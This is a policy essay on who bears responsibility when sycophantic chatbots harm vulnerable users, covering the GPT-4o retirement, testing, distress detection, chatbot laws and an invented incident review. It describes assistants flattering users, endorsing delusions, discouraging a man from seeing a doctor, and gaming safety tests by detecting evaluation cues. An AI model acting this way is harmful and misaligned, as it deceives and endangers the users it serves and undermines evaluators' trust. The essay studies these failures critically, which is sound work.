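The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that GPT-4o was known for pleasing people, so users' devotion to it may be a product of its training. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. If that is right, the protests against removing GPT-4o are weak evidence that it was good for the protesters.

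Every preference has causes, including a student's attachment to a patient teacher. Scanlon argues that outside causes don't make a choice worthless unless they break its connection with what the person values or will enjoy. That connection holds for users who loved GPT-4o because it helped them write and kept them company, but it is damaged for those who loved it because it praised their worst decisions and so hid how those decisions were hurting them. Researchers can't tell from a protest post which kind of user wrote it. They could learn more by asking people to use another model for a month and then comparing their sleep, their friendships and which model they would choose.

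Critics should be careful not to treat every protest as a symptom of attachment, because then no user could show that the model had helped.

Whichever explanation is right, a company that encouraged the attachment has some responsibility for how it ends. Lai argues that companies which cultivate companion-like models can't treat retiring one as just a technical change, and suggests archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new model. Goodin's principle supports this, since these users came to depend on a choice that only OpenAI could make. OpenAI could be right to withdraw a model and still owe its users a gentler ending than two weeks' notice.

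### When it is fair to hold the user responsible

Users can be responsible for harm, and it would be condescending to deny it. A lawyer who files a brief full of cases an assistant invented can't blame the company for her client's loss. She had been warned that assistants make mistakes, she was trained to check, and she could have looked up the cases in an afternoon. Her situation suggests four conditions for holding a user responsible.

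She knew about the danger and could apply that knowledge to her own work. A general suspicion, like the one Allan Brooks had about his chatbot's flattery, isn't enough.

She also had the capacity to act on what she knew. A diagnosis doesn't determine whether someone has this capacity, because a person with bipolar disorder may be well when he makes a decision, while a person with no diagnosis may lack the capacity after two nights without sleep. Teenagers have some of this capacity, so they bear some of the responsibility.

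Checking the cases was a reasonable alternative that would have taken her an afternoon. A lonely man can always close the app, but if nobody else talks to him, he would be giving up his only company, which is a much greater loss. That makes him less responsible, and even less so if he has looked for other help and found a six-month waiting list.

Finally, the design must not have undermined the other three conditions. An assistant can weaken a user's knowledge by telling him he isn't delusional, his capacity by keeping him up all night, and his alternatives by encouraging him to hide his plans from his family. A company whose product did these things can't fairly blame him for the results.

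Under these conditions, companies have their strongest case for blaming the user when he deliberately evades safeguards. If a healthy adult disguises a request to get help hurting a neighbour, he knows what he is doing and is fully to blame. The company may still owe the neighbour better safeguards, since blaming him does not protect her. A suicidal teenager who gets round a safeguard also knows that it exists, but he may be unable to use that knowledge to protect himself. It also matters whether he thought of the workaround himself or the assistant suggested it.

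A user can meet these conditions at the start of a conversation and stop meeting them later. On the first evening, the man with the number plates may be tired but still half amused by the coincidence, and able to ring his sister and laugh about it. By the tenth day he has hardly slept, he trusts the assistant more than he trusts her, and he no longer thinks there is anything to check. By then he bears much less responsibility for continuing to type, and the company bears more for its decisions about how the assistant replies.

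## What designers of assistants owe to vulnerable users

OpenAI can't know which ChatGPT users will become psychotic or suicidal, but its weekly estimates show that it expects some to. Its position is much like that of the studio that knows some players have epilepsy. A company in that position can test whether a new model validates dangerous beliefs, stop rewarding models merely for pleasing people, respond to signs of distress that its software already detects, look for harm after release, and withdraw a model that fails. None of this requires deciding whether a particular user would have fallen ill anyway. How much of it the company owes users depends on what each step costs and how well it works.

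### Testing before release

A useful test checks how a new model replies to people who sincerely describe delusions or suicidal thoughts. It should also include healthy people who say odd things, such as novelists and puzzle fans, because otherwise a model that treats everybody as ill would get a perfect score. Au Yeung and colleagues want developers to test every model for sycophancy and reinforcement of delusions before releasing it.

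Designers need to test assistants in long conversations as well as short ones. When Moore and colleagues gave models longer conversation histories, each extra 100 messages raised the share of replies with delusional content by about 4 percentage points and lowered the share that discouraged harm by about the same amount, even after accounting for the original chatbot's earlier replies.

The test also has to be large. If a model gives one dangerous reply in every 1,000, a test of 500 replies has a 61 per cent chance of missing the problem. With 3,000 replies, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Companies can afford to generate that many replies but not to have clinicians read them all, so most will rely on automated graders, which make errors.

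Realistic tests also reduce users' privacy. Moore and colleagues first used software to replace names and other identifying details in their chat logs. Eight researchers then read the selected passages and found details the software had missed. The team concluded that it couldn't reliably anonymise much longer histories, so it did not release them. The long conversations that make the best tests are therefore the hardest to share with outside researchers. Simulated users avoid this problem, though they may not behave like real patients.

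A company can pass a test without making its product safe. It might train the model on similar conversations until the score improves, or the model might respond to cues that it is being tested. Moore and colleagues suspect that their anonymised logs contained such cues, because the anonymising software sometimes inserted full names with professional titles into casual chat. They warn that a good score does not show that a model is clinically safe. OpenAI, whose newest models did best, helped fund their work, but so did Google, whose models did much worse.

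The company should also set the pass mark before it sees the results. Otherwise, users' approval can outweigh testers' doubts, as happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### Rewarding more than approval

A developer that trains a model on users' ratings should check separately whether the replies users liked were accurate and safe, and give that check enough weight to override the ratings. The penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived is one way to do this.

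Staff respond to rewards too. An engineer whose bonus depends on daily use has a reason to treat a jump in thumbs-up ratings as good news. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nearly 100 court orders and settlements from technology, public health and other fields, and recommends that courts make companies align product targets and pay with the safety goals of a settlement. Some of its authors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing chatbot companies, so they are not neutral about what courts should order.

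The main drawback of relying less on user ratings is that developers lose information about where a model is unhelpful. Users may also like the new model less. But a safer model does not have to be larger or slower. In Moore and colleagues' test, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini produced delusional content in 11.2 per cent of the relevant replies, compared with 15.6 per cent for the full GPT-5.4. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason lowered its rate by 2.6 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

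An assistant also doesn't have to refuse to talk. A classifier counted only 5.4 per cent of all the models' replies as refusals and 6.5 per cent as disclaimers. Refusal rates varied less between models than between types of conversation, so more frequent refusals probably don't explain the best models' scores.

If a penalty for agreement is too heavy, the model will start contradicting people who are right. A model can also learn to pass a safety check without becoming safer. In Williams and Carroll's experiments with simulated users, extra safety training and filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Moore and colleagues found that the written reasoning of one large Qwen model often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction. In one example, the reasoning was that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but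 was "alive" within the story through the user's love, though the user may not have thought it was a story.

### Responding to signs of distress

An assistant should respond differently if the company's software detects that a user may be in danger. But serious distress is rare in any given week, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are well.

Suppose a company scans the conversations of one million users with a detector that catches 90 per cent of those who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. By OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 per cent, 700 of the users would show such signs.

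| Share of other users flagged by mistake | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 630 | 9,993 | 6 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 630 | 999 | 39 per cent |

Companies can fairly cite these numbers against any law that would make them call the police or a relative whenever software flags a user. At the higher error rate, they would frighten nearly 16 healthy people for each unwell person they found. The same numbers are a much weaker objection to a gentle response. If the assistant stops endorsing the belief, asks how the user has been sleeping and mentions a doctor, a healthy person flagged by mistake only gets a slightly odd reply.

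An assistant's response should become stronger only as the evidence of risk does. A single strange message might justify a more careful reply, while a week of sleeplessness, growing certainty about a belief and talk of acting on it might justify an offer to connect the user with a crisis line. Contacting someone else needs the strongest evidence, because it can do harm. An alert may reach a violent parent from whom a teenager is hiding, and other users may stop confiding in anyone if they expect an alert. The California Supreme Court had a similar worry about counselling in *Nally*.

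OpenAI's tests of its updated GPT-5 are the best evidence that companies can do this, though studies of what happens to users afterwards would be more convincing.

### Monitoring and withdrawing a model

Some harms will appear only when millions of people use a model for months. Au Yeung and colleagues want monitoring similar to how regulators track the side effects of medicines after approving them. Doctors would report suspected cases, and regulators would look for patterns across products.

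Companies can run a stronger check themselves. Chapman and colleagues recommend holdout experiments, in which a company keeps a randomly chosen group of users on an unchanged version and compares them with everyone else. If the new version is safer, though, the holdout group faces more risk, so the company needs a rule for ending the experiment early.

Counts of crisis referrals can mislead. California will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in danger, because the software detects them better, or because it flags more people by mistake. It could fall because a company fixed its model so that fewer users reached a crisis, or because the company stopped looking for users in danger.

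Monitoring is useful only if the company will act on what it finds. The company should decide in advance what result would make it withdraw a model, and keep an earlier version ready. OpenAI replaced the failed GPT-4o update within days because it could restore the previous one. Catching problems early matters because withdrawing a model after a year of use is much harder on the people who depend on it, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. A developer that has let people download a model can't recall the copies, so it has to do more of its testing before release.

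### Safeguards that depend on the user

Companies often respond to criticism with tools that users or parents can switch on. Chapman and colleagues report that few people have used such tools on digital platforms. Most users keep a protective setting that is on by default, but they rarely find one that is off. Chapman and colleagues also warn against remedies that rely on users' consent, since people who see frequent prompts stop reading them. They would still require companies to offer the tools, because even a tool that only a minority uses gives those people some way to protect themselves.

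The common safeguards fail in different ways:

- **Warnings** ask users to doubt the assistant, which is hardest for people who are becoming deluded.
- **Break reminders** interrupt a long session but leave the replies before and after the break unchanged.
- **Parental controls** need a parent who knows about the account and links it to their own.
- **Crisis referrals** can save lives, but an assistant can keep validating a user's despair between them, as Adam Raine's parents allege ChatGPT did.

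Age prediction, in which software estimates a user's age from how they use the product, can protect teenagers whose parents know nothing about it, but it makes mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the software identifies 90 of them but also misclassifies 5 per cent of the adults. The company would treat 135 people as minors, and 45 of them, a third, would be adults. Those adults might have to hand over identity documents or a face scan to get the full product back.

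Changing how a model tends to respond works without anyone having to find a setting, read a notice or prove their age, and it also protects adults. The evidence for it is better, since models differed widely in how often they endorsed the same users' delusions. But that evidence is about the models' replies, while the evidence on user controls is about how few people use them, so the two can't be compared as measures of harm prevented.

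The strongest argument for safeguards on the user's side is that they don't affect other users. A parent can limit one child's use without changing the assistant for a widow who values its warmth. This argument works best for time limits and notifications, where people's needs differ. It is much weaker when the problem is an assistant that endorses delusions, which few users would ask for if they were well.

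### Laws on notices and laws on design

California's SB 243, which has applied since January 2026, consists mainly of notices and referrals, so a chatbot could comply and still tell a man that number plates were sending him messages. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and remind known minors to take a break every three hours.

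New York's first companion law, which AlgeriaTech dates to November 2025, also relies on crisis referrals and reminders that the user is not talking to a person. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the laws that Oregon and Washington passed in March 2026 as a new generation because they regulate engagement and design. Oregon's law requires operators to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that a narrower Tennessee law has, since July, barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

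| Law | Applies from | Main method | Limits on validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | November 2025 | Notices and referrals | None |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Notices and referrals | Only for suicide and self-harm content |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Referrals and design rules | Simulated emotional dependence, for minors |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Notices and design rules | Some engagement techniques, for minors |
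| New York S9051B | January 2027 | Banned features | Flattery and sycophancy, for minors |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Design rules, tests and audits | Excessive flattery and emotional reliance, for minors |

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, comes closest to the duties described above. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported it. Under GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery", encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern. By default, children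 can use the chatbot for at most one hour per session and two hours a day. Large operators must also have independent audits, the first by 2029.

If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. News reports that described a duty to alert parents therefore slightly overstated the requirement. However, the operator must try to notify a parent once it knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations.

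The law has gaps that matter for the user-responsibility argument. Its list of forbidden replies does not include endorsing a false belief, so a chatbot might be allowed to confirm a delusion if it did so calmly and without flattery. The risk assessment covers psychological harm only if the harm is severe and foreseeable "to a reasonable child". A company could use a boy's early psychosis as a defence by arguing that he was not such a child. That limit does not apply to physical harm, including suicide, or to the list of forbidden replies. Children and parents can sue over forbidden replies and failures in the crisis protocol, but only public prosecutors can enforce the duty to assess risks.

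SB 1119 repeals SB 243's break reminders and other duties toward known minors. The repeal appears to take effect in January 2027, six months before most of the duties that replace them.

Adults gain little from the protections meant for children unless an operator chooses not to determine users' ages. The operator must then give everyone those protections, which could make its assistant less flattering for all users.

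New York's governor signed a blunter law on 28 October 2026. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it bans 12 categories of features for minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists flattery and sycophancy among the banned features. Gluck told LaCasse that the categories are broad and partly undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A cautious company may wonder, for example, whether its assistant breaks the law by replying "Brilliant!" to a teenager who solves an equation. The Business Council objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would cover educational and research tools that benefit minors every day.

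An earlier print, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), barred chatbots from using what a minor had said about their health more than twelve hours before. This protects privacy but could get in the way of protecting a child, for example by stopping an assistant from noticing that a girl has slept badly all week. SB 1119 also turns off long-term memory by default, but makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe. The New York print voided any contract term, including in terms of use, that shifted liability under the law to the user.

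California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. According to DLA Piper (2025), it would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct. No developer can promise that about a language model, so the governor had reason to fear that the bill would in effect ban children from using them.

The European Union's AI Act covers adults as well. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator need not prove intent. But a company could argue that a model that flatters everybody doesn't exploit anyone's vulnerability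 in particular. An undiagnosed man in his first psychotic episode may also find it hard to show that he had a disability.

US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. This would settle the question OpenAI is contesting in California, though families would still have to prove that the design caused the harm.

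In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states, by Moore and colleagues' count, warned leading AI companies in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional GenAI presents a danger to the public, including children" (quoted in Au Yeung et al.). The letter demanded stronger safeguards against such outputs but created no new legal duty. It may matter mainly as evidence, because a company that received it will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen harm from a sycophantic model released in 2026. The letter does not help families whose relatives died before it was sent, including the Raines.

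### Reviewing an incident

Suppose the man with the number plates survives, and his family and the company agree to let an outside team investigate. The team gets his full chat log, his medical records, and the company's records of how it trained, tested and monitored the model. The findings that follow are invented.

The investigators first test whether another model would have answered him differently. They pick 50 of his messages from across the ten days and give each one, with the conversation up to that point, to three models, each of which answers it ten times. The model he used endorses his belief in 78 per cent of its 500 replies. A competitor's model does so in 8 per cent, and a newer model that the company had finished but not released in 5 per cent. The gap is already wide on the second day, before he had much chance to steer the conversation.

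That establishes that the model's disposition explains most of the validation, but not that the validation put him in hospital. To assess that, a psychiatrist reads the log alongside the user's medical records. On the second evening he asked whether he was being silly. On the third he wrote that his sister wanted him to see a doctor, and the assistant told him she might not be ready to understand. He cancelled the appointment an hour later. The psychiatrist thinks he would probably have needed treatment anyway, but that a plain answer on either evening would probably have got him treated sooner and shortened his stay. Another expert could reasonably disagree about how much difference it would have made.

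The company could easily have foreseen how he used the assistant. He broke no rules and hid nothing, and the company's own test set included a simulated user who saw messages in everyday objects.

According to the records, the company also knew before release that the model had endorsed delusions in 31 per cent of long test conversations, up from 9 per cent for the previous version. Managers approved the model because users preferred it. On the man's fourth day, a detector flagged his conversation as a possible psychotic episode, but the company used those flags only for statistics, so the assistant's replies did not change.

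The unreleased model shows that a safer design was available, and a trial measured its drawbacks for other people. In 20,000 ordinary conversations, the older model needlessly raised the possibility of illness 6 times and the newer one 30 times. The extra 24 people included a novelist and a man who collects number plates. The share of replies that users rated highly fell from 84 to 82 per cent. These drawbacks are real, but they are small compared with weeks in a psychiatric ward, and the company could have reduced them with more work.

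On these facts, the user-responsibility argument fails because, by the time the man might have needed to distrust the assistant, it had helped take away his reasons for doing so. His illness was a cause of what happened, but so was a design that the company knew was worse than its predecessor and could have replaced.

In a version of the case with different evidence, the man sends the same first message, but the assistant tells him plainly that the plates carry no message and that he should ring a doctor. It gives much the same answer each time he returns to the subject, and so do the other two models when investigators replay his messages. The detector flags him on the second day, and the assistant offers to help him write to his sister. He closes the app and fills a notebook with plates instead. His doctor's notes show that he had described the same belief two weeks before he first opened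 the app, and that it had been growing at the same pace ever since.

The argument holds in this case because his illness, not the design, explains the harm. The company might learn something from his log about reaching people who stop listening, but it would not owe him compensation for an illness that its product neither caused nor worsened.
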